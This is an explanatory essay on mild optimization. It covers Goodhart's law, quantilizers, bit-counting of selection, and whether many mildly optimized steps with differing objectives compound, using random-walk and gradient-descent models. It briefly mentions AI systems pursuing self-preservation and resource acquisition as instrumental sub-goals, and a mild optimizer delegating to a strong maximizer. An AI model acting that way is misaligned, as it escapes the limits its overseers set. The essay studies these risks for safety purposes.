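# Whether many mildly optimized steps need the same objective to add up to strong optimization

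## Mild optimization and the question of whether it adds up

In AI safety research, a system optimizes mildly when it chooses an option that scores well on some measure without searching for the one that scores best. The encyclopedia-style entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of a request to paint one car pink. A mild system paints the car and stops. A system that optimizes without limit might go on to cover everything in reach with pink cars, or keep working on the twentieth decimal place of its score. Most writing on the subject concerns one choice at a time, but real systems make long runs of choices. It is an open question whether many mild choices can together produce a result as extreme as a single very hard search would find, and whether they can do so when they do not all serve the same objective.

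### Why anyone wants less optimization

The case for mildness starts from proxies. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, as exam marks stand in for learning. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern later generalized the point to any measure that people turn into a target, and applies it to AI benchmarks. Once developers train on data that contains the test items, or report only their good scores, the score increasingly measures the tuning rather than the ability. AI researchers now use "Goodhart's law" to mean that a proxy tends to diverge from what it stands for when something optimizes it hard.

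How hard the proxy is optimized matters. *Another view of quantilizers* uses the example of a paperclip factory. Among ordinary factories, those with higher output tend to be more valuable to their owners. But a factory with extremely high output is probably quite bad for its owner, because reaching that output has meant sacrificing everything else the owner cares about.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a long survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The mildest is regressional. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get decent players, but worse ones than the general trend between height and skill would predict. In the causal kind, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, which is why carrying an umbrella does not bring rain. In the extremal kind, optimization reaches cases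 where the old correlation no longer holds. In the adversarial kind, another agent manipulates the proxy. The four appear roughly in this order as optimization increases, and weak optimization may not reveal that stronger optimization will lead to the extremal kind.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on recent mathematics to say when optimizing a proxy does damage. They consider a proxy *M*, the true goal *G* and the gap between them, ξ = *M* − *G*, and select an ever smaller fraction of candidates with the highest *M*. The result depends on whether the goal or the gap has the heavier tail, meaning which more often takes extreme values. If the goal does, harder selection continues to help. As the gap's tail grows heavier, more of the top scorers have a large error, and the correlation between *M* and *G* among them falls to zero. In the worst regime the correlation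 turns negative, and further selection lowers *G*. The proofs cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues add that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, since nobody can write *G* down, and they conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization as a matter of principle. They also claim that the worst regime is a plausible default, but this rests on a judgement about how many ways a proxy can fall short of human wishes and does not follow from the theorems alone.

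### The quantilizer

An obvious way to limit optimization is satisficing, which means setting a threshold and accepting anything that meets it. This allows mild choices but doesn't require them. If the rule is to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car, then a plan with a 99.999999% chance also passes, whatever its effects on the neighbourhood, and so does a plan to build a machine that maximizes.

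Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. An agent that follows the rule, called a quantilizer, uses a score and a distribution of actions that somebody already trusts, such as the actions people would ordinarily take. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with the same relative odds as in the trusted distribution.

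Suppose an office manager wants a smaller electricity bill and has a list of 1,000 ordinary plans, all equally common in similar offices. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 ranks them by expected saving and picks one of the best 100 at random. With *q* = 1, it would imitate ordinary behaviour. As *q* gets closer to zero, it behaves more like a maximizer, which always picks the top plan.

The rule is attractive because it guarantees a limit on the expected harm that the score leaves out, even if nobody knows what that harm is or which plans cause it. Suppose one of the 1,000 plans saves power by cutting off a refrigerator full of vaccines, a ruinous loss that the score doesn't count. Picking at random from the whole list would select that plan one time in 1,000. The quantilizer selects it at most one time in 100, because no plan's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/*q*, here ten. A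 maximizer might select it every time, since cutting off the refrigerator may well save the most power. The same reasoning covers any harm whose measure cannot fall below zero. In expectation, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% does at most ten times as much harm as picking from the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much.

All of this depends on the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution would come from and how to estimate its average error. It also warns that lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk rises, possibly until a sudden failure.

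### Counting selection in bits

A unit of optimization helps in comparing one strongly optimized choice with many mildly optimized ones. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization in bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of getting the second best of eight outcomes, which is in the top quarter and so counts as 2 bits. A one-in-a-million outcome is about 19.9 bits.

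Bits can measure how strongly a rule selects among plans. A rule that picks at random from the top fraction *q* has a strength of log₂(1/*q*) bits, so picking from the best tenth has a strength of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of plans the rule keeps. The plan it picks may rank higher than the rule's strength implies. For example, the 50th best of 1,000 plans is in the top twentieth, which corresponds to about 4.3 bits.

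The unit has two weaknesses. *How to measure optimisation power* points out that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is, so a plan could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one and only slightly better. The count also depends on what would have happened by default. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, so the same outcome carries a different number of bits in each place. This dependence on the default matters a good deal for sequences, because every step may change what counts as ordinary for the next one. Once the office has carried out its first plan, the next list of 1,000 ordinary plans starts from the changed office.

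### The worry, and two positions on it

The quantilizer's guarantee covers a single draw. Bits from independent selections add, so two picks from the best tenth total about 6.6 bits, and a long chain of such picks soon exceeds anything one would call mild. MIRI noted in 2015 that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Compounding is easy to confuse with a different failure, in which a system makes one apparently modest choice that hands the job to a strong optimizer. A lazy engineer, for example, might build a powerful optimizer because that takes less effort than doing the work. *Mild optimization* treats this as the central unsolved difficulty. It says a quantilizer has some resistance, since ordinary actions rarely hand the job to a maximizer, but *Embedded Agency* gives no special reason to expect a quantilizer to build its successors as quantilizers. In this failure,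 the strong optimization comes from one identifiable step, whereas compounding could produce it even if every step passed inspection.

On one view, mild steps compound only when they push toward the same target. A total count of bits doesn't show which target each bit served. If the office's first choice favours cheap plans and its second favours quick ones, 6.6 bits of selection have taken place, but only 3.3 of them bear on price. If the target changes at every step, the sequence resembles a random walk, a series of steps in unrelated directions, whose typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If some of the targets conflict, later steps undo earlier ones. People who hold this view can also appeal to coherence arguments that choices which don't serve one set of preferences will work against each other and waste effort. On this view, an extreme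 outcome is a sign that something pursued one aim throughout, and a system without a lasting aim is safer than the number of its choices suggests.

The other position accepts the arithmetic of the random walk but denies that real steps are usually so unrelated. Steps may add up to strong optimization without all having the same objective. Their objectives might differ in nearly everything but share a small component, which adds up across steps while the varying parts largely cancel. Or the objectives might have no final goals in common but still call for the same means. Maier and colleagues list self-preservation and the acquisition of resources among the sub-goals that help with a wide range of final goals. Or somebody outside the process might keep only the steps that meet a certain standard, whatever their aims.

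A defender of the first position can fairly reply that the shared component is a consistent target, only a diluted one. If both sides accept this, most of the disagreement is then about how large the shared component must be, and over how many steps, for its effect to exceed the scatter. The reply works less well for the common means and the outside standard, because it is unclear whose target is supposed to be consistent in those cases.

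### What "consistent objective" can mean

That unclarity comes from the phrase itself, which covers three conditions that need not occur together.

People may use "the same objective" to mean a goal that is represented inside the system and that the system consults whenever it makes a choice. Dovetail, an optimization research group, reserves the word "agent" for roughly this case. It uses "optimizing system" more broadly, for anything whose states move up some ordering, including a ball rolling into a valley, even though the ball has no goal. A similar proposal in the comments under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is that an agent needs numerical values for outcomes because it has to weigh gambles against one another, but that natural selection and gradient descent (the procedure that trains a neural network by many small adjustments) don't need them. Other commenters disputed this distinction,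 and one argued that everything trivially has a utility function.

A second meaning of "the same objective" is that the steps push the world in the same direction. The ball does this without having a goal. It is just as common for steps to serve one goal while pushing in different directions. A traveller bound for one city might walk north to the station, turn back for a forgotten ticket, and then ride east. An observer who compared only the directions of her steps would badly underestimate how purposeful the trip was.

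"The same objective" can also mean a single outside standard that determines which steps are kept. For example, twenty people might revise a document, each for private reasons, while an editor accepts only the changes that shorten it. The document gets shorter even though none of the twenty wants that, and their proposals, before the editor selects from them, might have no overall tendency to shorten it.

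Much apparent disagreement disappears once the meaning of "strong results need a consistent objective" is fixed. The claim is false of the ball if the objective has to be inside the system. If the claim is about the direction of push, it is nearly a truism, since large net movement in one direction requires the pushes in that direction to outweigh the others. The interesting claims fall between these readings and concern what it takes to produce a persistent push in a given system, and whether only a lasting goal can do so.

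### What depends on the answer

If compounding does require one fixed objective, developers can easily guard against it by varying the objectives. For example, they could change the measure between rounds of training or give successive tasks to systems with different instructions. No single measure would then come under the accumulated pressure that, according to Goodhart's law, makes a measure unreliable. However, steps that cancel each other out would not add up to anything useful either. Maier and colleagues observe that current general-purpose models already go through several stages of training whose objectives partly conflict, but they regard this mix as one more obstacle to guarantees about safety.

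If steps can add up under a weaker condition than having the same objective, the safeguard fails in a way that would be hard to notice. An inspector could check each step, find 3.3 bits of selection and a different objective every time, and approve the whole sequence, even though a component shared by those objectives or an outside standard had pushed the result to an extreme on some measure that nobody was watching. Limits on single steps would still help, since they slow the process and leave more chances to stop it, but they would not cap the total. Maier and colleagues ask for a limit on the overall pressure on a system, and a rule about single steps provides one only if we know how the steps add up.

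So we have to ask the question about particular systems and settle four things for each. The first is what counts as a step, which could be a plan, a generation of plants, an update to a network or an action by an agent. The second is the step objective, meaning what the selection at that step favours. The third is how far the step objectives agree. Agreement between two steps runs from −1 for opposed objectives through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones, and ρ is the average over all pairs of steps. The fourth is what accumulates, if anything. In the office, the steps are monthly choices of plan, the step objective is the expected saving, and ρ is 1 for as long as the manager keeps the same score. The state of the building accumulates, including whatever the score leaves out.

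## A hundred choices, each the best of ten

A small model shows how far a long run of mild choices can go, and how much that depends on whether the choices share an objective. A point starts in a space with many directions. At every step, a chooser draws ten random moves and keeps the one that goes furthest in the direction of that step's objective. The point makes that move, and the next ten moves start from its new position. The distance each random move covers along any given direction is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A move taken at random therefore gains nothing on average in any direction, while the best of ten gains an average of 1.54 in the direction used to choose it.

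Picking the best of ten is mild in the quantilizer's sense. The chooser can only keep a move it drew, so the chance of keeping a given kind of move is at most ten times the chance that a single draw produces one. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has the same limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives a family of such limits for the best of *K* samples, and its limiting case is exactly this factor of *K*. The quantilizer would gain slightly more per step, about 1.75, because it always picks from the top tenth of all possible moves, while ten draws sometimes contain nothing good.

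### One objective throughout

If every step has the same objective, the gains add, and 100 steps travel 154. A hundred blind moves would end up around zero, with a standard deviation of 10, so the selected run lies about 15 standard deviations out. Blind moves would get that far with a probability of roughly 1 in 10⁵³, which corresponds to 176 bits. Yet no step applied more than 3.3 bits of selection, which limits the whole run to 332.

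The figure of 332 is a generous upper limit, since about a third of the time the best of ten draws isn't in the top tenth of all possible moves. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives a fairer count. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which selection raised the probability of the outcome. The usual formula for a single choice among *K* candidates is log *K* − (*K* − 1)/*K*. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can miss the true value by an unlimited margin in some cases, but is exact when scores never tie, as here. For ten candidates it gives about 2.0 bits, and so 202 bits for the run. That still exceeds 176, mainly because selection also makes the steps more even in size, which doesn't move the point any farther.

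To get the same result from one choice, the chooser would have to draw something like 10⁵³ complete sequences of 100 moves and keep the best. The step-by-step chooser drew 1,000 moves in all. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves a version of this for strings of symbols whose rewards add up. The number of samples needed to raise the average reward per symbol by a fixed amount grows exponentially with string length if the chooser compares whole strings, while the number needed per symbol doesn't depend on length if the chooser selects one symbol at a time. For example, suppose each symbol is a fair coin flip, with heads worth 1 and tails 0, and the target average is 0.75. The chooser can reach that target by flipping twice for each symbol and keeping a head if there is one, which takes 200 flips for 100 symbols. A plain string of 100 flips contains 75 or more heads about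 once in 3.5 million tries.

Language models show a weaker form of the same effect. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) describes a method that draws several short continuations of an unfinished answer, keeps the one a scorer rates highest, and continues from there. It reached the same reward as choosing among whole answers, with up to ten times fewer candidates at a time. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives upper bounds on the KL divergence between the original model and a similar method that balances several rewards. The bound rises from 2.9 nats (about 1.44 bits each) with two candidates per block of text to 27.7 with sixteen. Each bound for this method is about 15 times the formula's value for one choice, which would make sense if a typical answer had about 15 blocks. KL divergence adds up this way whatever the blocks were selected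 for, so it doesn't measure anything about the selection except how much took place.

The model's figure of 154 rests on two assumptions that make it easy for mild choices to add up. First, each move starts from where the last one ended. If the chooser instead drew ten positions around the original starting point each time, the hundredth choice would be no further out on average than the first, at 1.54. Second, good moves never become scarcer, whereas an office that has already halved its electricity bill will struggle to find the next saving.

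### Objectives that partly agree

If the objective changes from step to step, we can represent each step's objective as an arrow of length 1, with *u*₁ for the first step, *u*₂ for the second and so on. The agreement between two steps is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which equals the dot product *u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ. On average, selection pushes the point 1.54 along the current arrow and not at all at right angles to it, so the average total push after *n* steps is 1.54 × (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ).

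To find its length, square the sum and multiply out. Each arrow times itself gives 1, and there are *n* such terms. The remaining *n*(*n* − 1) terms pair one step with another, and their average is ρ by definition. Hence:

squared length of the summed push = 1.54² × (*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ)

The formula gives the lengths below for 100 steps. The other columns compare each push with the combined result of 100 blind moves, which has a spread of 10 along any line.

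| ρ | Length of the summed push | Standard deviations of blind movement | Chance that blind moves get as far in that direction | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1.5 | 6% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 2.2 | 1.5% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5.1 | 1 in 5 million | 22 |
| 1 | 154 | 15.4 | 1 in 10⁵³ | 176 |

The top row is the random walk, and it supports the view that unrelated choices add up to little. After a hundred selections with unrelated objectives, the result lies 1.54 standard deviations out, the same as after a single best-of-ten choice. The hundred choices involve up to 332 bits of selection, but no single direction shows more than about 4 bits.

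The lengths leave out random movement. Each chosen step also moves the point at random in every direction that the step's objective ignores. In a space of 1,000 directions, this random movement alone would put the point about 316 from its start after 100 steps, twice as far as selection would push it if every step had the same objective. But it amounts to only about 10 in any one direction, and it would occur without any selection.

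The formula also shows where agreement begins to matter. The first term, *n*, comes from the random walk, and the second, *n*(*n* − 1)ρ, comes from agreement. They are equal when ρ is 1/(*n* − 1), or about 1/*n*. For 100 steps this threshold is about 0.01, which is why the second row of the table looks so much like the first. For 10,000 steps it is about 0.0001, so a ρ of 0.01 is far above it. The summed push is then about 1,546, ten times the 154 expected from a random walk of the same length.

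Even with ρ this small, all the objectives can share a component. Suppose each arrow combines one direction common to all steps with a part specific to its own step. If the common direction has a weight of 0.1 in every arrow, ρ between any two steps is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each arrow is then about 84 degrees from the common direction, and each choice gains only 0.154 along it. After 100 steps, the shared component has contributed 15.4 and the varying parts together 15.3. After 10,000 steps, the figures are 1,539 and 153. Blind moves would by then have scattered by 100 along the common direction, so the run is about 15 standard deviations out, as extreme as 100 steps with one undivided objective. A ρ of 0.01 therefore makes the process a hundred times slower but doesn't limit how far it can go.

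Anyone comparing the objectives two at a time would probably miss this. In a space of 100 directions, two unrelated arrows typically show an agreement of about 0.1, positive or negative, by chance, which is ten times the value at issue. Only an average over a great many pairs would reveal it. The common direction may still count as a consistent target in the diluted sense, but it accounts for 1% of each arrow's squared length, so nobody describing what a particular step selected for would think to mention it.

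The extrapolation from 100 choices to 10,000 assumes that ρ stays the same, and it may not. Suppose the chooser keeps each objective for ten steps and then switches to an unrelated one. Over 100 steps, this gives a ρ of about 0.09 and a push of 49. Over 10,000 steps, ρ falls to about 0.0009, because a much smaller share of the pairs of steps have the same objective, and the push is 487. The push grows only tenfold with a hundred times as many steps, as in a random walk with longer strides. We can't tell from ρ measured over a short run whether the objectives will stay correlated over a longer one.

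Opposed objectives cancel. If odd steps select for north and even steps for south, 100 steps produce an average push of exactly zero, even though each step is as selective as before. Each step agrees completely with 49 others and opposes 50, so ρ is −1/99. Raising ρ from about −0.01 to +0.01 therefore raises the average push from zero to 22. Over 100 steps, ρ can't be lower than −1/99, because the squared length of the total push would be negative, so 100 objectives can't all be perfectly opposed to one another as two can.

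### Chains of quantilizers

Judging the risk of harm that the score leaves out requires knowing how much selection raises the probability of any given action, not just how far the steps move along their objectives. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that if a rule puts much more weight on some action than the trusted distribution does, all of the hidden harm could lie in that action. The quantilizer's cap of 1/*q* limits that extra weight, and MIRI reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep the expected harm this low.

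When quantilizers are chained, their caps multiply, so *n* quantilizers with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10ⁿ times more likely. Whether the expected harm grows as fast depends on how the harm comes about.

If each action does its own damage regardless of the others, the total damage is a sum. Each term is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under ordinary behaviour, so the sum is too. A hundred months of quantilized office plans would do at most ten times the expected harm of a hundred months of ordinary ones. Taylor's guarantee for repeated choices covers this case, since it assumes a series of independent games in which the score and the hidden harm both add up across games.

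Harm that requires a combination of plans is different, because the increases in probability multiply. Suppose that one plan on January's list cancels the office's backup generator, and one on February's list moves the building to a cheaper electricity supply that the utility is allowed to interrupt. Neither does much damage alone, but together they spoil the vaccines. Under ordinary behaviour, each plan comes up one time in 1,000, and the pair one time in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can raise each to one in 100, and the pair to one in 10,000, which is a hundredfold increase. For a combination of *n* steps, the factor is (1/*q*)ⁿ.

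Neither bound requires the months to share an objective. January's score could be the cost of maintenance and February's the electricity bill, and the harmful pair of plans could still become a hundred times likelier. But this happens only if each plan scores in the top tenth for its month. If either plan ranks lower, the quantilizer never picks it, so the pair cannot occur. When the scores are unrelated to the harm and to each other, each plan has a one in ten chance of being in its month's top tenth. Its probability rises tenfold if it is and falls to zero if it isn't, so on average the risk is unchanged.

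That average rises when the steps agree. Suppose the two scores share a feature that puts either both plans on the shortlist or neither. There is then a one in ten chance that the risk rises a hundredfold, so the average risk rises tenfold. Over *n* steps tied together in this way, it rises by a factor of (1/*q*)ⁿ⁻¹. Unrelated objectives therefore protect against harmful combinations on average, but the particular objectives someone uses may not.

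Taylor gives an example of the gap between the two kinds of harm. In each of two games, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. Ordinary players name all numbers equally often. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 that treats each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. If all the hidden harm lies in such pairs, this quantilizer does 64 times as much harm as ordinary play. A quantilizer that treats the two games as one decision picks from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that sum to at least 1.5, and does only 8 times as much harm as ordinary play.

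Taylor gives a more extreme case, in which a program buys or sells one share every minute. Ordinary behaviour is an even mix of buying and selling, so no single trade can become more than twice as likely as usual. Unknown to the designers, another computer records a 1 for every sale and a 0 for every purchase, and after a million minutes it runs the record as software. If the trades happened to spell out a dangerous program, each one would still have been within the twofold limit. The example shows that the assumption of additive harm can fail badly, though Taylor adds that separately quantilized trades would not lead to this outcome, because nothing in the minute-by-minute score would favour the dangerous sequence.

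Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 work, which LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists among the extensions of Taylor's idea, weakened the assumption of independence. In Kosoy's setting, a system moves among a finite number of states, and each action affects which state comes next. Each state carries an unknown penalty, and the penalties add up over time. The rule compares how often a candidate policy (a way of choosing actions) visits each state with how often a trusted policy does, and it lowers the candidate's score in proportion to the largest ratio. Because this limits the run as a whole, the factors no longer multiply from step to step. Finding the best policy under the rule takes a manageable amount of computation.

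However, the guarantee covers only penalties that depend on the current state. To cover a harm that depends on the history, like the trading record, the state must include that history, and a record of a million trades has 2^1,000,000 possible values. The same entry on LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could build, and the number of possible states here is one example of the practical difficulty.

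Treating the whole run as one decision gives up most of the power gained by choosing step by step. With 100 moves and a single objective, as before, a chain of quantilizers with *q* = 0.1 would travel about 175, while one quantilizer with the same *q*, applied once to complete sequences of 100 moves, would travel 17.5. Designers could also keep the separate choices and divide the tenfold allowance among them, but each step could then raise probabilities by only 2.3%. Each step would discard the worst 2.3% of moves and choose at random from the rest, and the run would travel 5.5. A low cap on the total limits extreme results, both good and bad.

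Carey points out that the quantilizer's guarantee, even for a single choice, assumes the score may omit harms but not benefits. If ordinary behaviour also does a great deal of good that the score omits, a quantilizer may stop doing it, and each step in a chain can lose a little more. When the omitted harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, Carey finds that only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guaranteed minimum.

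### Random walks that reach an irreversible point

So far, distance has meant how far the point is from its start when the run ends. But some harm can't be undone, so it depends on whether the point crosses a certain line at any time during the run. For example, a firm that goes bankrupt in March can't benefit from good luck in April.

A simple random walk moves one unit left or right with equal probability at each step. After 100 steps it is typically about 10 units from its start, and only 2.8% of walks end 20 or more units to the right. If irreversible harm lies at 20, walks that reach it and then come back count too. The reflection principle gives their share. Swapping left and right in every step after a walk first reaches 20 turns a walk that ends short of 20 into an equally likely one that ends beyond it, and vice versa. The two groups are therefore equally common, and 1.8% of walks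 end beyond 20. The chance of reaching the irreversible point within 100 steps is 2.8% + 1.8%, or about 5%.

Within 1,000 steps, the chance of reaching the harm is 53%, although no step was more likely to go right than left. If the harm lies 20 units away on both sides, the chance is about 9% within 100 steps and 94% within 1,000. A walk with no overall push can therefore do irreversible damage given enough time, provided the harm is fairly close.

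The proviso matters a good deal. A random walk has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of reaching harm at a distance of 200 within 1,000 steps, while a walk that always went right would get there in 200. If the steps are spread evenly over 100 directions, the movement along any one of them is a tenth as large, so it takes a hundred times as many steps to run the same risk of crossing a given line. But a space with more directions has room for more such lines.

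The order of the steps also matters for designers who hope to make objectives cancel. Fifty best-of-ten choices for north followed by fifty for south return the point to its start on average, as strict alternation does, and ρ is −1/99 either way. But after the first fifty choices, the point is on average 77 units north. If the irreversible line is at 20, thirteen consecutive steps with the same objective are enough to reach it on average, and later steps can't undo that, whatever they select for.

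## Gradient descent, where every step has a different objective

Nearly every modern AI model is trained in many small steps, each with a slightly different objective. A neural network computes its output using a large set of numbers called parameters. Developers choose a loss, which is a score for how badly the model does on an example, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A language model's loss on a passage is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers it.

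Stochastic gradient descent computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, because using all the training data at every step would take too long. It moves the parameters a short way against that gradient, draws a new batch, and repeats. A setting called the learning rate controls how far the parameters move. Each step is mild because it improves the model a little on the current batch, rather than finding the parameters that would suit that batch best.

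In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-style language models on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. With about 524,000 tokens in each batch, that takes about 38,000 steps. One batch might contain more recipes and the next more tax law, so each step favours slightly different parameters. The finished model still predicts text far better than any model someone could find by trying parameters at random.

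### Why small steps follow the average

The explanation is older than modern neural networks. Suppose a toxicologist wants to know the dose that kills half the insects of some species, and can test one insect at a time. She lowers the dose a little after each death and raises it a little after each survival. Trials with different outcomes move the dose in opposite directions, and no single trial reveals the dose she wants. Robbins and Monro proved in *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951) that a rule of this kind still finds it.

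Their proof tracks the expected squared distance between the current dose and the right one. The average effect of the trials reduces the squared distance by an amount proportional to the step size *a*, since a dose that is too high kills more than half the insects and so comes down more often than it goes up. The randomness of individual trials increases the squared distance by an amount proportional to *a*². If *a* is 0.01, *a*² is 0.0001, so the reduction outweighs the increase until the dose is close. Twice as many steps of half the size cover the same distance on average, with half the random variance.

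If the steps have a fixed size, the dose keeps fluctuating. For it to settle on the right value, the steps must shrink fast enough that the squares of their sizes have a finite sum, but slowly enough that the dose can still reach that value. Robbins and Monro show that sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions.

Stochastic gradient descent applies the same idea to millions or billions of parameters. The gradient for a random batch is the gradient of the average loss over all the data, plus a deviation that averages zero across batches. Over many steps, the shared average gradient adds up and the deviations largely cancel, so the run as a whole follows the average objective even though no step computes it. The 1951 proof doesn't guarantee a good neural network, because it assumes one adjustable number with one right value, and a network's loss can have many points where the average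 gradient is zero. Researchers found by experiment that training usually reaches a good one.

### Two opposing pulls on one number

A model with a single parameter, *x*, shows what happens when the objectives openly conflict. One objective is to have *x* at +1 and the other is to have it at −1. The loss is (*x* − *c*)², where *c* is the current target, and its gradient is 2(*x* − *c*). With a learning rate of η, each step is therefore:

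*x* ← *x* − 2η(*x* − *c*)

Each step closes a fraction 2η of the gap between *x* and the current target. Suppose the target alternates between +1 and −1, and *x* starts at 10.

If η is 0.05, the first step takes *x* to 9.1 and the second takes it to 8.09. Both steps move *x* down even though their targets differ, because both targets lie below it. Once *x* is between the targets, every step undoes most of the one before, and *x* ends up swinging between about +0.05 and −0.05.

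If η is 0.5, each step closes the whole gap. The parameter jumps to +1, then to −1, then back to +1. The steps don't accumulate, since the hundredth leaves the parameter exactly where the second did.

The two runs have the same objectives in the same order. The average of the two losses is lowest at 0, where it equals 1. The run with small steps gets very close to this minimum, although no step had 0 as its target. The run with large steps stays at an average loss of 2. The results differ because the step size determines how much earlier targets still affect *x*. Apart from a shrinking contribution from its starting point, *x* is a weighted average of past targets. With an η of 0.05, the latest target has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on, so dozens of steps contribute. With an η of 0.5, the latest target has all the weight.

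If three pulls in four are toward +1 and the fourth is toward −1, the average target is 0.5, and *x* settles near it when the steps are small. If the pulls repeat in the order three up, one down, *x* moves between about 0.42 and 0.58. If the order is random, *x* typically strays about 0.2 from 0.5. Large steps would put *x* at +1 three-quarters of the time and at −1 the rest of the time.

*Incremental Gradient, Subgradient, and Proximal Methods for Convex Optimization* (Bertsekas, 2015) describes the same pattern for a large class of methods that use one component of the objective at each step. Far from the solution, a step on almost any component moves roughly toward it, and these methods can be much faster than methods that compute the full gradient. Near the solution, a method with a constant step size usually oscillates over a distance roughly proportional to that step size.

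Mild steps therefore combine conflicting objectives into a compromise that may be nobody's aim, whereas strong steps overwrite each other. This means that limiting each step can fail to limit the total optimization. In this example, the steps accumulate because they are mild, and making each one milder would bring *x* closer to the optimum of the average objective.

Where the compromise lies depends on details that people may not have realized they were choosing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, call a point Pareto-critical if no small move from it would improve every objective at once. Every value of *x* from −1 to +1 qualifies, so the objectives alone don't determine where *x* settles. The frequency and strength of the pulls also matter. If the pulls alternate but those toward +1 are three times as strong, *x* again settles near 0.5.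 Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found this kind of imbalance in language models. Some tasks produced much larger gradients than others and so dominated the updates, even though the model didn't learn correspondingly more on them.

Small steps can overwrite each other too, if the same objective lasts long enough. With an η of 0.05, fifty steps toward +1 take *x* from 0 to about 0.99, and fifty steps toward −1 then take it to about −0.99. The objectives blend only if they change before the steps have moved *x* far.

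### Four tasks in one language model

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, ran such a comparison on a real model. They took a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, already trained for step-by-step reasoning, and trained it further on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming. In some runs they mixed the four tasks, and in others they trained on one task at a time, in stages. They also compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce answers it is given, with reinforcement learning, which has the model write several answers of its own and makes the better ones more likely. The results, as percentages of correct answers, were as follows.

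| Further training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Reinforcement, mixed | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Reinforcement, in stages | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

The supervised runs behave much like *x*. The model improves on all the tasks when they alternate within a mixture, though some gains are within the margin of error. If each task instead gets its own long stage, the model ends up worse at all of them than before training, and its logic score falls from 31 to 9.

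Reinforcement learning in stages did no such damage. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the changes. Supervised training on a single task moved the parameters by an average distance of 7.4, and reinforcement learning by only about 0.03. The cosines between changes for different tasks were 0.1 or more in magnitude for supervised training, some of them negative, and around 0.00001 for reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that small steps coexist and large ones overwrite each other, but it doesn't prove it, because reinforcement learning also trains on the model's own answers, which may by itself keep the changes from interfering with each other.

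Zhu and colleagues then trained a separate copy of the model for each task and added all the changes to the original. On six benchmarks, the copies trained by reinforcement learning had gained an average of 9.3 percentage points, and the combined model kept 6.6 of them. With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, the combined version kept 3.3 of 6.5 points. Adding the changes from supervised training left both models well below where they began. So changes in nearly unrelated directions can persist when added together, and the result can be strong on several measures that have no common target. The steps within each task did have a common target, though, so someone who thinks compounding needs one can still apply that claim to each measure separately.

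Other measurements cast doubt on whether the tasks are this unrelated. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also compares the changes that reinforcement learning makes in different domains, and reports that these changes affect many of the same parameters and have modestly positive cosines. Counting how often gradients have a negative cosine doesn't settle how related the tasks are either. *CORD* (2026) reports on a model that learned an online shopping task from a reward and from imitating another model at the same time. The two gradients had a negative cosine in 1,322 of 2,741 batches, or 48.2%, which isn't evidence of severe conflict because two unrelated directions would have a negative cosine half the time.

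Some methods remove the conflicting part of each gradient before combining the gradients. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), large studies found that ordinary training does just as well once the task weights are tuned. Plain averaging seems to work despite a good deal of conflict.

### How fast the objectives may change

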